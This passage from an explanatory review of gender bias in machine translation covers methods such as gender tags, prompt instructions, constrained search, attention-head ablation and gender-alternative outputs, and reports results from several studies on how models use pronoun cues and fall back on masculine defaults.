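Every training set raised accuracy, but the sentences about one person also taught the models to apply a gender to everybody in a sentence. With the first two sets, the models gave the pronoun's gender to the other person even more often than to the person the pronoun referred to. Saunders and colleagues suspect that the models gave the gender to whoever came first, which was the other person in about two-thirds of the test sentences.

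Training on full sentences about two people of different genders almost eliminated the spread of the gender tag to other people in the sentence. In German, this training gave somewhat lower accuracy than the one-person sentences did. The higher scores from the one-person sentences are partly misleading, though, because a model that applies the tag to everyone gets the tagged person right without having to identify them.

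### Stating the gender in a prompt

Large language models can follow a request about gender without special training. In *Gender-specific Machine Translation with Large Language Models* (2024), Sánchez, Andrews and colleagues gave Meta's open model Llama 2 eight English sentences, each with a masculine and a feminine translation, and asked for both translations of a new sentence. For "I have friends who are orphans", the two Spanish translations are *Tengo amigos huérfanos* and *Tengo amigas huérfanas*.

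BLEU against feminine reference translations rose from 30.92 with an ordinary prompt to 39.55 with a request for the feminine version. Requesting the masculine version barely changed the score against masculine references (41.57 to 41.63), because the model already tended to produce masculine translations.

The feminine versions sometimes had agreement errors. For "I have friends who are Hispanic people", the model wrote *Tengo amigos que son personas hispanos*. It left *amigos* masculine and also used the masculine adjective *hispanos*, although *personas* is always feminine and requires *hispanas*.

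A request for a feminine version applies to everyone in the sentence, including those whose gender the English specifies. Sánchez and colleagues tested this on BUG sentences, which contain a gender cue. In Spanish, accuracy was 50.0% with an ordinary prompt, 49.4% for the masculine version and 34.2% for the feminine one. The feminine version was also less accurate than the ordinary translation in the other five languages. These results suggest that the model sometimes switched gender mechanically, although Sánchez and colleagues conclude that it didn't, because the masculine and feminine versions of general text differed by only 1.4 BLEU points on average.

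A prompt can avoid this by giving each person's gender separately. In *Fine-grained Gender Control in Machine Translation with Large Language Models*, Lee, Koh and colleagues (2024) added notes such as "for the doctor, use she/her; for the nurse, use he/him". When only the speaker's gender was in question, the method raised ChatGPT 3.5's accuracy on TED talk sentences from 54.0% to 96.5% in Spanish, with similar gains in French and Italian.

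Sentences about two people were harder. When neither person's gender was clear from the English, accuracy for women was up to 24.2 points lower if the prompt specified that the other person was a man than if it specified that both were women. Lee and colleagues call this gender interference.

On WinoMT, they gave the person without a pronoun the opposite gender to the person with one. The figures below are for ChatGPT 3.5 translating into Spanish.

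| Genders stated in the prompt | Accuracy, person with a pronoun | Accuracy, other person |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 62.4% | 41.6% |
| Other person only | 39.2% | 93.9% |
| Both people | 84.3% | 91.1% |

Stating one person's gender made the model much worse at following the other person's pronoun. Stating both genders corrected most of this problem, and the pattern was the same in French and Italian. Users of this method should therefore specify everyone's gender, even where the English already makes it clear.

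The problem also occurs with retraining. Lee and colleagues tested a translation model that earlier researchers had retrained to follow pronouns. In Spanish, the retraining raised the model's accuracy for the person with a pronoun from 72.0% to 91.2%, but it reduced how often the model gave the other person the opposite gender from 34.0% to 3.0%.

### Required words and agreement

Companies often want fixed translations for technical terms, and researchers have developed ways to make a system use words from a glossary. The same methods could make it use a gendered noun such as *doctora*. A hard constraint changes the search for a translation so that the output must contain the word. A soft constraint puts the word in the input, and the model learns in training to use words supplied this way.

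Most early systems of both kinds inserted the word exactly as given, according to *Rule-based Morphological Inflection Improves Neural Terminology Translation* (2021), and this works badly in languages where words change form. Inserting a noun of the correct gender doesn't guarantee that the words around it will agree. A system that inserts *doctora* but otherwise defaults to masculine forms could write *El nuevo doctora está cansado*, with a masculine article and two masculine adjectives.

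In *End-to-End Lexically Constrained Machine Translation for Morphologically Rich Languages*, Jon, Aires and colleagues (2021) found that 46% of the errors made by an English-to-Czech model trained to copy required words involved agreement. They instead supplied dictionary forms and trained the model to inflect them. For example, the input for "Price increase is planned mainly in larger municipalities" ends with *obec* ("municipality") and *plánovat* ("to plan"), and the correct translation contains the inflected forms *obcích* and *plánováno*.

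Jon and colleagues then compared how the two kinds of model handled dictionary forms. The model trained to copy produced the form found in the reference translation 61.3% of the time, less often than a model with no required words (68.8%). The model trained to inflect reached 82.4%, and most of its remaining mismatches were correct forms that differed from the reference.

*Facilitating Terminology Translation with Target Lemma Annotations* (2021) describes a similar method that attaches the target word's dictionary form to the English word it translates. *Rule-based Morphological Inflection* instead uses grammatical rules to choose the inflected form before translation begins.

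These papers are about terminology, so their solution needs some care when applied to gender. A dictionary lists *cansada* under the masculine *cansado*, and it may list *doctora* under *doctor*. If the glossary supplies *doctor* and lets the model inflect it, the model again determines the gender. The glossary has to list *doctora* as a separate entry and leave only the article and adjectives to the model.

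### Searching among gender variants

*First the Worst* (Saunders, Sallis and Byrne, 2021) presents a method that changes how the system searches for a translation, without retraining the system or changing the input.

Translation models build a sentence piece by piece. In beam search, the model keeps a fixed number (such as 4 or 20) of the most likely partial translations at each step and ends with that many candidates. The system normally outputs the most likely one. The candidates often differ only in synonyms or verb tenses, so all of them may give a person the wrong gender.

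Gender-constrained beam search produces a more useful list:

1. The model translates the sentence normally, and the program keeps the most likely translation.
2. The program looks up the gender variants of each word. In Spanish, *el* can stay as it is or become *la*, and *médico* can stay or become *médica*.
3. It combines these variants into a network of permitted sentences. The two words above give four combinations, including the ungrammatical *el médica* and *la médico*.
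4. The same model searches again, but only within this network. The new candidates differ from the original translation only in grammatical gender.

The program then reranks the candidates. It takes the person's gender from the user or infers it from the pronoun, and finds the words that refer to that person in each candidate. A candidate gets one point for each of these words that has the right gender. The program picks the candidate with the highest score and uses the model's probabilities to break ties.

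One test sentence is "The broker called the client because she had new stocks to recommend." An ordinary search produced four German candidates, all with a male broker (*der Makler*). The constrained search produced a candidate that began *Die Maklerin rief den Kunden an*, and the reranking selected it. The client stayed masculine because the program does not score the client's gender.

The search can still miss the right variant. For "The teacher explained the situation to the chief and felt understood by her", the four constrained candidates varied the gender of the teacher and the pronoun, but all four used the masculine *dem Chef* for the chief.

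The table gives WinoMT accuracy with 20 candidates.

| Candidates | How the program chooses | German | Spanish | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Most likely | 59.0% | 46.4% | 46.8% |
| Gender variants | Most likely | 59.0% | 48.3% | 47.3% |
| Ordinary | Reranking, correct gender supplied | 74.3% | 63.5% | 59.3% |
| Gender variants | Reranking, correct gender supplied | 84.2% | 66.3% | 65.3% |
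| Gender variants | Reranking, gender inferred | 81.8% | 63.5% | 62.8% |

Producing the variants had almost no effect by itself, because the model still scored its original translation highest. Reranking ordinary candidates added 12 to 17 points, so the candidates had often included a translation with the right gender that the model ranked too low. Combining the two steps added 18 to 25 points. With just four candidates, the combined method reached 77.9% in German but only 55.7% in Spanish and 54.5% in Hebrew.

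These gains, like those from Sharma and colleagues' search, may be slightly overstated because the reranking checks gender in much the same way as WinoMT's scoring. The reranking also ignores agreement in the rest of the sentence and relies on the model's probabilities to rank faulty combinations lower. The method requires access to the model's search, which users of a commercial translation service don't usually have.

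### Tags and instructions in newer language models

In *Can Explicit Gender Information Improve Zero-Shot Machine Translation?*, Tran, Vu and colleagues (2025) tested constraints on five Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They had the models translate WinoBias sentences in which a pronoun determines one person's gender. The target languages were German, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish.

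The method first has a separate model, Llama 3.3 70B, complete the statement "In this context, the gender of 'carpenter' is". The program compares the probabilities the model assigns to "male" and "female" and keeps the more likely answer, which was correct 99.34% of the time. It then adds the answer to the translation prompt, either as a tag, "carpenter (female)", or as an instruction, "Use the feminine form for 'carpenter'". If the tag appears in the translation, the program removes it.

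Tran and colleagues measured overall quality with COMET, a model that estimates how good a translation is. Tags raised the score in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and language, but by at most 1.3 points on a 100-point scale. Instructions were less consistent. They raised the score in 14 combinations, and the changes ranged from −1.2 to +1.2 points.

The differences were larger when a language model judged the translations. It preferred translations made with tags to those made without them by 20 to 42 percentage points, and the margins for instructions ranged from 1 to 48 points. However, the judge's prompt included the gender hint and told it to check whether the translation complied, and the judge was the same model that had inferred the genders. Tran and colleagues don't report gender accuracy for the translations, so the study supports the claim that hints help but doesn't show how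 many gender errors they remove.

One of their examples shows a problem that an overall preference can hide. In "The mechanic fixed the problem for the editor and she charged a thousand dollars", "she" is the mechanic. Without the tag, Qwen 2.5 72B made the mechanic a man and the editor a woman in Italian (*il meccanico*, *la redattrice*). With the tag, it made both women, which corrected the mechanic but left the editor feminine without any cue in the English. The researchers didn't measure how often the hints affected the other person.

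### Tagging from English into Ukrainian

In *Mitigating Gender Bias in English-Ukrainian Machine Translation Models*, Ivanovs, Welsh and Selenica (2026) found that tagging made translations more masculine. They used a script to put a female, male or neutral tag at the start of 1,287 English sentences about occupations, then further trained two older translation models, OPUS-MT and mBART, on these sentences and their Ukrainian translations. They tested the models on 81 occupations in ten sentence patterns: two about a woman called Anne, two about a man called Tom and six with no gender cue.

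They also tried correcting the original models' translations by giving each one to Lapa, a language model adapted to Ukrainian, with an instruction to put the occupation in the required gender.

| Sentence | Model | Original | With tags | Corrected by Lapa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anne is a … | OPUS-MT | 13.6% | 19.8% | 79.0% |
| Anne is a … | mBART | 42.0% | 8.6% | 82.7% |
| Anne is an experienced … | OPUS-MT | 37.0% | 4.9% | 58.0% |
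| Anne is an experienced … | mBART | 58.0% | 0.0% | 70.4% |
| Tom is a … | OPUS-MT | 91.4% | 95.1% | 93.8% |
| Tom is a … | mBART | 91.4% | 97.5% | 95.1% |

Tagging raised accuracy for Tom but lowered it in three of the four cases for Anne. The share of all translations with feminine forms fell from 15.4% to 5.4%, although 20% of the English sentences were about a woman. After Lapa's corrections, the share was 22.9%.

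The overall accuracy figures don't show most of this. Tagging raised OPUS-MT's accuracy from 76.39% to 77.59% and lowered mBART's from 81.81% to 77.47%. A masculine translation counts as correct whenever the English gives no gender, so a system that made everyone masculine would score 80%.

Ivanovs and colleagues suggest that the tags conflicted with what the models had already learned, and that 1,287 sentences were too few to change it. The tags may also have been misleading. The script looked for gendered words anywhere in the sentence, so it tagged "What's her teacher's name?" as female, while the Ukrainian translation makes the teacher masculine. Training on such sentences would teach a model that a female tag can go with a masculine occupation. The script's list of male words also includes "carpenter" and "soldier", two of the occupations in the test.

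Because the study had no comparison model trained on the same sentences without tags, its results can't show whether the tags or the additional training caused the shift towards masculine forms. They do show that supplying the right gender isn't enough if the model hasn't learned what the tag means.

Lapa's corrections were much more successful, but they didn't always produce full agreement. The annotators counted a translation as feminine if the occupation or any related adjective or verb was feminine. Their guidelines include the example *Anna ye dosvidchenoyu naukovtsem* ("Anna is an experienced scientist"), in which the adjective is feminine and the noun is masculine. The accuracy figures for Anne therefore include some sentences that are only partly feminine. After correction, accuracy was still lowest for women in male-stereotyped occupations, at 62.9% for mBART and 52.9% for OPUS-MT.

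### Who supplies the gender

Every constraint depends on a person or program to supply the correct gender. Speaker tags require information about who is talking, and *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2019), a literature review, notes that this information can be expensive to obtain. Stafanovičs and colleagues suggest that users of chat services and social media could state their own gender, but the researchers' labels have no option for non-binary people.

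A program can find a gender cue if the text contains one, but it may introduce its own bias. In experiments by Stafanovičs and colleagues, supplying the correct gender reduced the accuracy gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences to 1.7 points in German and 2.8 in French. When AllenNLP inferred the gender, the gaps were 11.1 and 10.1 points, probably because AllenNLP made more mistakes when the pronoun went against the stereotype.

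However, Saunders and colleagues used a different language model, RoBERTa, to place the tags in their 2020 study. It agreed with human annotators on 84% of WinoMT sentences and did equally well on stereotypical and anti-stereotypical ones. Tran and colleagues report 99.34%, which suggests that newer models have largely solved this task for short sentences with one clear pronoun.

The cue may also come from elsewhere in the document. *First the Worst* includes a news sentence about a candidate named Calderon, "who had led polls before election day". The German for "who" must be masculine or feminine here, and the model chose the masculine *der*. Earlier sentences showed that Calderon was a woman, and reranking with that information as a constraint selected *die*.

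A wrong constraint can make a translation worse than no constraint. When Tran and colleagues deliberately gave models hints with the wrong gender, COMET scores fell below the scores without hints for every model and language, by up to 2.8 points, even though each sentence contained a pronoun that contradicted the hint.

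## The case that the model's default is the obstacle

Manna and colleagues argue that adding context or lexical constraints to the input can't be the whole remedy, because translation models often choose the wrong gender even when the sentence already contains a cue. In *Are We Paying Attention to Her?*, they gave three English-to-Italian models sentences in which "she" refers to a mechanic. Although the pronoun was enough for a reader to identify the mechanic's gender, the models used the masculine form and never produced the feminine *la meccanica*. If a model doesn't use a cue already in the sentence, it may not use an added one either.

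The argument rests on three studies. The 2025 study tested older translation models. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, from March 2026, tested large language models and measured which gender they choose when the cue is neutral. *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026), published in November, extended the tests to four languages and switched off parts of the models to see how they use "he" and "she".

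### Minimal pair accuracy

Minimal pair accuracy tests whether a model uses the pronoun or follows a stereotype. To measure it, Manna and colleagues arranged WinoMT's sentences in pairs that differ only in the pronoun. One pair is "The analyst consulted with the librarian because she knows a lot about books" and the same sentence with "he". The pair counts as correct only if the Italian has *la bibliotecaria* for "she" and *il bibliotecario* for "he".

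minimal pair accuracy = pairs with both translations correct ÷ all pairs

Suppose a test has 1,000 pairs of sentences, each with one "he" sentence and one "she" sentence, and a system always uses the masculine form. It gets every "he" sentence right and every "she" sentence wrong, so its gender accuracy is 50%. Its minimal pair accuracy is 0%, because a pair counts as correct only if both sentences are right.

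A system that always follows the job stereotype also scores 50% and 0%, because only one sentence in each pair fits the stereotype. Flipping a coin for each sentence would give 50% and 25%. A system that always gives the same translation for the same input can get the second score above 0% only if the pronoun affects its output.

### Prior bias

To measure prior bias, the split between masculine and feminine forms when the cue is neutral, Manna and colleagues replaced the pronouns in WinoMT with "they" and adjusted the verbs. One sentence became "The developer visited the hairdresser because they needed to cut their hair." They then calculated how often the model chose the masculine:

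masculine share = masculine translations ÷ (masculine + feminine translations)

The calculation leaves out translations in which the grammatical analyser finds no gender. About half of the test's occupations are stereotypically female, so a system that followed only stereotypes would have a masculine share of around 50%. A much higher share indicates a masculine default.

The sentences still contain a pronoun, and a model might treat "they" as a plural covering both people. The result may therefore be different for a sentence like "The new doctor is tired", which has no pronoun.

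### Results in Italian

The first two studies used the same test in the same language, so their results are comparable. OPUS-MT, NLLB-200 and mBART are the older translation models. TowerBase and TowerInstruct are versions of Llama 2 with additional training for translation. Llama 2 and the two Tower models each have 7 billion parameters.

| Model | Gender accuracy | Minimal pair accuracy | Masculine share with "they" |
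|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT | 42.6% | 6.1% | – |
| NLLB-200 | 57.0% | 30.2% | – |
| mBART | 60.9% | 38.5% | – |
| Llama 2 | 48.9% | 13.1% | 85.3% |
| TowerBase | 47.4% | 12.3% | 85.6% |
| TowerInstruct | 58.6% | 36.7% | 75.2% |

The gender accuracy figures seem to include WinoMT's 240 sentences with a neutral pronoun, which a model can't get right in a language with only two genders. A system that always chose the masculine would therefore score about 47%, not 50%. Llama 2 and TowerBase scored barely higher than that, and OPUS-MT scored lower. Counting only the sentences with "he" or "she", TowerInstruct's accuracy works out to about 62%.

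TowerInstruct's errors can be broken down further. As noted earlier, it was right on 75.9% of the sentences that fit the stereotype and 49.7% of those that didn't. Since each pair contains one of each, subtracting the 36.7% of pairs that were fully correct gives the rest:

| Outcome for the pair | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both translations correct | 36.7% |
| Only the stereotypical one correct | 39.2% |
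| Only the anti-stereotypical one correct | 13.0% |
| Neither correct | 11.1% |

In about half of the pairs, TowerInstruct got exactly one translation right. In most of these pairs, it presumably gave the person the same gender both times, so one of the two translations was correct by luck.

The older models also changed the gender of some occupations much more easily than others. Stereotypically female occupations made up 82% of the pairs that OPUS-MT translated correctly, 69% for NLLB-200 and 62% for mBART. All three could use the masculine form for a librarian when the sentence contained "he", but they had much more trouble using the feminine form for a stereotypically male occupation when it contained "she". A masculine default explains this pattern, because it favours the same form as "he" for a male librarian, while both the default and the stereotype work against "she" for a female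 mechanic.

Moving to large language models did not by itself solve the problem. mBART, an older and smaller kind of system, was slightly more accurate than TowerInstruct on both measures.

The scoring itself adds some errors. It counted 12.8% of TowerInstruct's translations as wrong because the analyser found no gender in them. Manna and colleagues reached the same overall conclusions when they recalculated with all of these translations counted as right.

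### Other signs that models underuse the pronoun

Attanasio, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2023), in *A Tale of Pronouns*, reached a similar conclusion by another method. They had two instruction-following models, Flan-T5 and mT0, translate WinoMT into Spanish and German, then estimated how much each English word had contributed to the translation of the occupation. When the models gave a woman the wrong gender, the pronoun's contribution was about 14% lower than when they got it right, but there was no such pattern for men.

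The same weakness appears outside translation. In *Is She Even Relevant?*, Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026) trained a Dutch version of BERT, a model that turns text into numerical representations. They found the line dividing words for women from words for men in those representations, then checked which side an occupation fell on in short sentences such as *Zij is een loodgieter* ("She is a plumber"). When the pronoun went against the occupation's stereotype, the occupation often stayed on the wrong side of the line, and occupations with a generic form tended to stay on the male side even after "she". The pronoun is the first word of a four-word sentence, so the problem can't be that it is too far away or might refer to someone else.

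This result comes from one fairly small model and concerns its representations, not its translations. Still, it makes it less likely that the errors on WinoMT come only from the test's slightly awkward two-person sentences.

### Four target languages

In November, Manna and colleagues tested five models on 1,582 pairs, translating from English into Italian, Spanish, French and German. They added Google's Gemma 2 and two translation models built on it, GemmaX2 and TowerPlus, each with 9 billion parameters.

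| Minimal pair accuracy | Italian | Spanish | French | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 12.9% | 16.4% | 15.5% | 20.4% |
| TowerInstruct | 33.3% | 43.6% | 37.9% | 46.5% |
| Gemma 2 | 10.2% | 20.4% | 10.4% | 23.9% |
| GemmaX2 | 43.2% | 72.2% | 55.8% | 68.1% |
| TowerPlus | 64.3% | 87.0% | 70.5% | 79.9% |

| Masculine share with "they" | Italian | Spanish | French | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
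| Llama 2 | 85.8% | 85.6% | 81.4% | 87.3% |
| TowerInstruct | 76.3% | 77.7% | 73.3% | 77.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 85.7% | 87.4% | 83.7% | 86.1% |
| GemmaX2 | 78.1% | 73.4% | 73.0% | 69.1% |
| TowerPlus | 89.1% | 92.8% | 90.6% | 89.4% |

TowerInstruct scores 33.3% in Italian here and 36.7% in the March study, so differences of three or four points between models mean little. Most of these models differ by far more than that, and the three translation models rank in the same order in every language.

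TowerPlus has the highest minimal pair accuracy in every language and also the strongest masculine default. In Spanish, it translated the person as masculine 92.8% of the time when the pronoun was "they", but it got the gender right in both the "he" and "she" versions for 87.0% of pairs. A model can therefore have a strong default and still use cues well. For sentences that contain a cue, the important measure is how often the cue overrides the default.

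This weakens the simplest version of the argument, that the default itself causes the errors. A better explanation is that the errors come from failing to use the cue, and the default determines whom they affect. If a model that defaults to masculine forms 90% of the time fails to use a pronoun as a cue, its translation will usually be right for a man and wrong for a woman.

A model that translates well in general doesn't necessarily use cues well either. *Multilingual Machine Translation with Open Large Language Models at Practical Scale* (Cui, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports that GemmaX2 performs competitively with Google Translate and GPT-4-turbo on standard quality tests. GemmaX2 still failed on more than half of the Italian pairs.

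### Switching off attention heads

These results show how often the pronoun changes the translation, but not how the model uses it. The November study therefore examined attention heads, the parts of a language model that carry information from one word to another. A model has many layers, each with several heads. When the model produces a word, each head gives a weight to every earlier word, including those in the English sentence, and passes on information from these words in proportion to their weights.

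The two earlier studies had found attention heads that put unusual weight on the pronoun while the model was processing the occupation. One head in the fifteenth layer gave "she" an average weight of 0.11 in Llama 2, 0.17 in TowerBase and 0.19 in TowerInstruct. The weight on the pronoun was 0.04 or less when the models were producing the word for the other person in the sentence, so the head didn't simply give pronouns high weight everywhere. "She" also tended to receive more weight than "he".

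However, a head can put weight on a word without affecting the output. Manna and colleagues tested for an effect by switching heads off:

1. They selected the pairs that a model had translated correctly. From these they kept the cases in which the model gave the correct article, such as *la* for a woman, a higher probability than the wrong one.
2. They ranked all the model's heads by the average weight each put on the pronoun while the model produced the article and the occupation. They made separate rankings for "he" and "she".
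3. They switched off the top head by setting its output to zero, then the top two together, and so on up to 20.
4. At each step, they recorded the probabilities of the masculine and the feminine article. The article comes before the noun, so it is the point at which the model commits itself to a gender. In the models' ordinary translations, article and noun agreed at least 97% of the time.
5. As a control, they repeated the procedure with the same number of heads chosen at random.

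The experiment covered TowerInstruct, GemmaX2 and TowerPlus in Italian, French and Spanish. German was unsuitable because its articles don't identify gender reliably. *Der*, for example, is masculine in some grammatical cases and feminine in others.

Switching off as many as 20 random attention heads barely changed the probabilities. Switching off the top-ranked heads moved probability from the feminine article to the masculine one in sentences with "she", but had little effect in sentences with "he". In TowerInstruct, which has 1,024 heads, the masculine article became more likely than the feminine one after four heads were switched off in Italian, five in French and six in Spanish.

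The table gives the flip rate, the share of cases in which the model changed from the correct article to the wrong one. The number of heads is the number beyond which switching off more made little further difference.

| Language | Model | Heads switched off | Flip rate with "she" | Flip rate with "he" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | TowerInstruct | 4 | 74.3% | 9.5% |
| Italian | GemmaX2 | 12 | 49.6% | 8.2% |
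| Italian | TowerPlus | 7 | 27.2% | 0.6% |
| French | TowerInstruct | 5 | 79.1% | 4.3% |
| French | GemmaX2 | 17 | 51.9% | 8.1% |
| French | TowerPlus | 16 | 27.8% | 1.4% |
| Spanish | TowerInstruct | 6 | 74.7% | 6.2% |
| Spanish | GemmaX2 | 17 | 51.1% | 5.0% |
| Spanish | TowerPlus | 15 | 19.2% | 0.6% |

Occupational stereotypes made a large difference to how often GemmaX2 translated women as men. In Italian, it did so for 69.8% of women in stereotypically male occupations and 31.3% of those in stereotypically female ones. The gaps in French and Spanish were similar. In TowerPlus, the stereotype made almost no difference for women.

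Manna and colleagues interpret the results as evidence of a correction mechanism. In their account, the model defaults to the masculine, and "she" has to trigger a correction through a small number of heads. Without those heads, the masculine remains. "He" needs no correction, so losing the heads does little harm. They point to a similar finding in speech translation, where removing the acoustic signs of a speaker's gender changed many more feminine forms to masculine than masculine forms to feminine.

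### How far the experiment supports the argument

The experiment establishes a causal effect, which the earlier attention studies could not do. The outputs of a few identifiable heads help produce the feminine article in these sentences, and the random control makes it unlikely that general damage to the model explains the result. But this doesn't show that the model handles gender only in those heads. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue more generally, in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, that switching off a group of components shows what happens on the prompts tested but doesn't prove that the behaviour has a unique location in the model.

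Comparing the flip rates with prior bias suggests how much of the pronoun's influence passes through these heads. If switching them off removed all of it, the model should fall back on its default, and the flip rate should be close to its masculine share with "they". This is nearly true of TowerInstruct, which flipped 74% to 79% of the feminine cases and has a masculine share of 73% to 78% in the same languages. TowerPlus flipped only 19% to 28%, although its masculine share is around 90%, so "she" must still affect the output through other parts of the model. The comparison is rough because the flip rates cover only cases that the model had got right, but it suggests that the pronoun's influence depends on a few crucial heads much more in TowerInstruct than in TowerPlus.

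One such route could be a backup. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of language models in general, found that when researchers switch off one layer's attention heads, a later layer can take over their function. A low flip rate therefore doesn't prove that the heads play little part in normal use. Information about "she" may also reach the article indirectly, through heads that attend to another word that already carries it. Ranking heads by their attention to the pronoun would miss these heads.

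A component can also be necessary without being sufficient. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes tests that disrupt part of a working model, which show whether the part is necessary, from tests that restore a part in a disrupted model, which show whether it is sufficient. Manna and colleagues ran only the disruptive kind. To test sufficiency, researchers could insert the heads' outputs from a "she" sentence while the model translates the "he" version and check whether the article becomes feminine.

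The random control also does not show that the heads specialise in gender. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested groups of components that other methods had linked to particular tasks, such as addition or answering science questions. Switching off a task's own group did more damage than switching off random components, but for one of their two methods it did hardly more damage than switching off a group linked to a different task. The heads in the translation models might likewise be important for connecting any two related words, including those that determine gender. Testing the heads on sentences that are difficult for reasons other than gender would settle this.

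The most important limit for the argument is that the experiment used only translations that were already correct. It explains how the models succeed with "she" when they do, but it doesn't show that their ordinary errors occur because the same heads fail to respond. That is a reasonable guess, and Attanasio and colleagues' finding that the pronoun contributes less to wrong translations supports it, but testing it would require an experiment on the errors.

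### What translation training changes

One reply to this argument is that training can reduce these models' failure to use cues. Additional training for translation raised minimal pair accuracy by 20 to 67 points in all twelve comparisons between a base model and a model built on it. Users of a well-trained model may therefore get much more from the cues they supply.

The kind of training matters. According to *Tower* (2024), the developers of TowerInstruct first continued Llama 2's general training on text in many languages to produce TowerBase, then trained TowerBase on instructions for translation tasks. The March study tested each stage. Continued training barely changed minimal pair accuracy (13.1% before, 12.3% after), although attention to the pronoun rose. Accuracy rose to 36.7% after the training on instructions. Manna and colleagues suggest that the model had already learned to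 pick out the pronoun before this last stage taught it to act on it.

From Llama 2 to TowerInstruct, accuracy rose from 23.3% to 52.0% for women but fell from 80.8% to 72.9% for men. Part of the change was therefore a general shift towards feminine forms, which also appears in the lower masculine share with "they". This shift does not explain the whole change, because minimal pair accuracy also rose, and producing more feminine forms regardless of the pronoun would not make more pairs fully correct.

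In the November results, better use of cues and a weaker default do not always go together, although the March evidence suggested that training produced both. TowerInstruct and GemmaX2 have masculine shares 8 to 17 points lower than those of the models they came from. TowerPlus's share is 3 to 7 points higher, although it started from the same Gemma 2 as GemmaX2.

The two models were trained quite differently. Cui and colleagues continued Gemma 2's training on a mixture of single-language text and translations, then fine-tuned it on about 196,000 translated sentence pairs. Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) describe a longer process for TowerPlus in *Tower+*. Translation made up only about 22% of the fine-tuning examples, and the rest covered tasks such as mathematics, programming and following instructions. Two further stages rewarded the model for preferred answers and for following precise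 requests, such as changing the format of a date while translating.

Training on precise instructions might help a model use a pronoun to choose the right gender. The stronger masculine default might come from the human preferences used in training, some of which were corrections by professional linguists. When the English gives no gender, the masculine is the traditional choice in all four target languages, and the linguists may well have kept it. Neither explanation has been tested directly, because no study has compared TowerPlus before and after each training stage.

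The amount of attention is not a reliable indicator of the improvement either. In Spanish, GemmaX2's minimal pair accuracy was 52 points higher than Gemma 2's, but on the pairs both models got right, its overall attention to "she" was no higher.

### What more input can still do

On this argument, extra input could be part of the remedy but not all of it. In *Beyond "To whom it may concern"*, restating the person's gender in the prompt raised strict accuracy from 59.2% to 65.2% on sentences that already contained a gender cue. The model had the information both times, so repeating it must have made the model more likely to use it. More than a third of the translations still failed the test, though the strict rule also rejects some acceptable ones.

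Examples in the prompt can also help a model use gender cues better, even though they add no facts about the person. Attanasio and colleagues began Flan-T5's prompt with four sentences and their human translations, chosen because the model had made least use of the pronoun in them. Accuracy in Spanish rose from 65.1% to 72.2%. Four random examples raised it to only 68.9%, so much of the benefit came from showing the model the kind of sentence it tended to get wrong. In German the gain was just over 2 points. The effect also varied by occupation, and the gap between men and women widened for some, including farmers and vets.

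These gains are modest compared with the difference between Gemma 2 and TowerPlus, so the choice of model may matter more than a repeated cue. Repeating the cue is still worthwhile for someone who can't choose the model, but the translation needs checking.

### The models behind the evidence

The systematic tests of large language models in these studies cover only open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and those in the 2025 study were older than the others. None of the three studies measures minimal pair accuracy or prior bias for a large commercial model. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* did find the masculine default in every system it tested on translation out of Basque, including GPT 5 and Claude 4 Sonnet. But a model can have a strong default and still use most cues, as TowerPlus does, so this result doesn't show how often larger models overlook a pronoun.

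For ChatGPT there are only single examples. In March 2025, September 2025 and July 2026, it translated a male housekeeper as *la governante*. This example is less clear than it looks, because the Italian masculine *il governante* normally means someone who governs a country, so a translator would need a different word for a male housekeeper.

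## The case for offering alternatives when the source gives no gender

Even a model that used every cue perfectly would have to guess the doctor's gender in "The new doctor is tired" if the rest of the document never revealed it. Giving the model more of the document wouldn't help, and a program that added a gender tag would be making the gender up. Advocates of alternatives conclude that the system shouldn't choose on its own. It can show several versions, use a form that leaves gender open, or ask the user. The reason, according to *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* (Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos, 2025), is that a model that favours one answer when nothing in the input settles the question must be relying on a bias.

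Offering alternatives is compatible with using lexical constraints, because a user who picks the feminine version is supplying a constraint after the translation instead of before it.

### Every combination from one translation

"The secretary was angry with the boss" doesn't give either person's gender, so it has four correct Spanish translations. The simplest way to offer a choice is to translate the sentence twice, once with everyone masculine and once with everyone feminine, but this omits the two translations in which one person is a man and the other is a woman. *Generating Gender Alternatives in Machine Translation* describes a system that lets the user set each person's gender separately.

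| Secretary | Boss | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| Man | Man | El secretario estaba enojado con el jefe. |
| Man | Woman | El secretario estaba enojado con la jefa. |
| Woman | Man | La secretaria estaba enojada con el jefe. |
| Woman | Woman | La secretaria estaba enojada con la jefa. |

Each additional ambiguous person doubles the number, so a sentence with *n* of them has 2ⁿ translations. The system doesn't write them all out. It produces one translation that gives both forms of every phrase that depends on gender:

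(El secretario / La secretaria) estaba (enojado / enojada) con (el jefe / la jefa)

It also links each pair of forms to an English word. The first two pairs belong to "secretary" and the last to "boss". If the user specifies that the secretary is a woman, the program uses the feminine form from both of the secretary's pairs, so it can't produce *El secretario estaba enojada*. The words outside the brackets never change, so the versions differ only in gender, not in tone or vocabulary.

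The system also has to detect when the source already gives a person's gender. In "The lawyer fought to keep his child, who is a gangster, safe from the judge", "his" shows that the lawyer is a man, so the Spanish translation needs only *el abogado*. The judge and the child each get two forms, and the article before *gángster* changes to match the child's gender.

Ordinary translations don't contain such pairs, so the researchers wrote a program to add them to existing training data:

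1. A language model marks each English word for a person as masculine, feminine or ambiguous.
2. If any are ambiguous, a translation model rewrites the existing translation with all the ambiguous people masculine, then with all of them feminine. As in the search that Saunders and colleagues designed, it can change only the gender of words.
3. The program compares the two versions and groups the phrases that differ into pairs.
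4. Another language model links each pair to the English word it depends on.

A translation model trained on the resulting data produces the pairs and links by itself. The researchers tested it on a mix of ambiguous sentences and MT-GenEval sentences whose gender is clear. The BLEU gap in the table is the difference in BLEU score between masculine and feminine versions.

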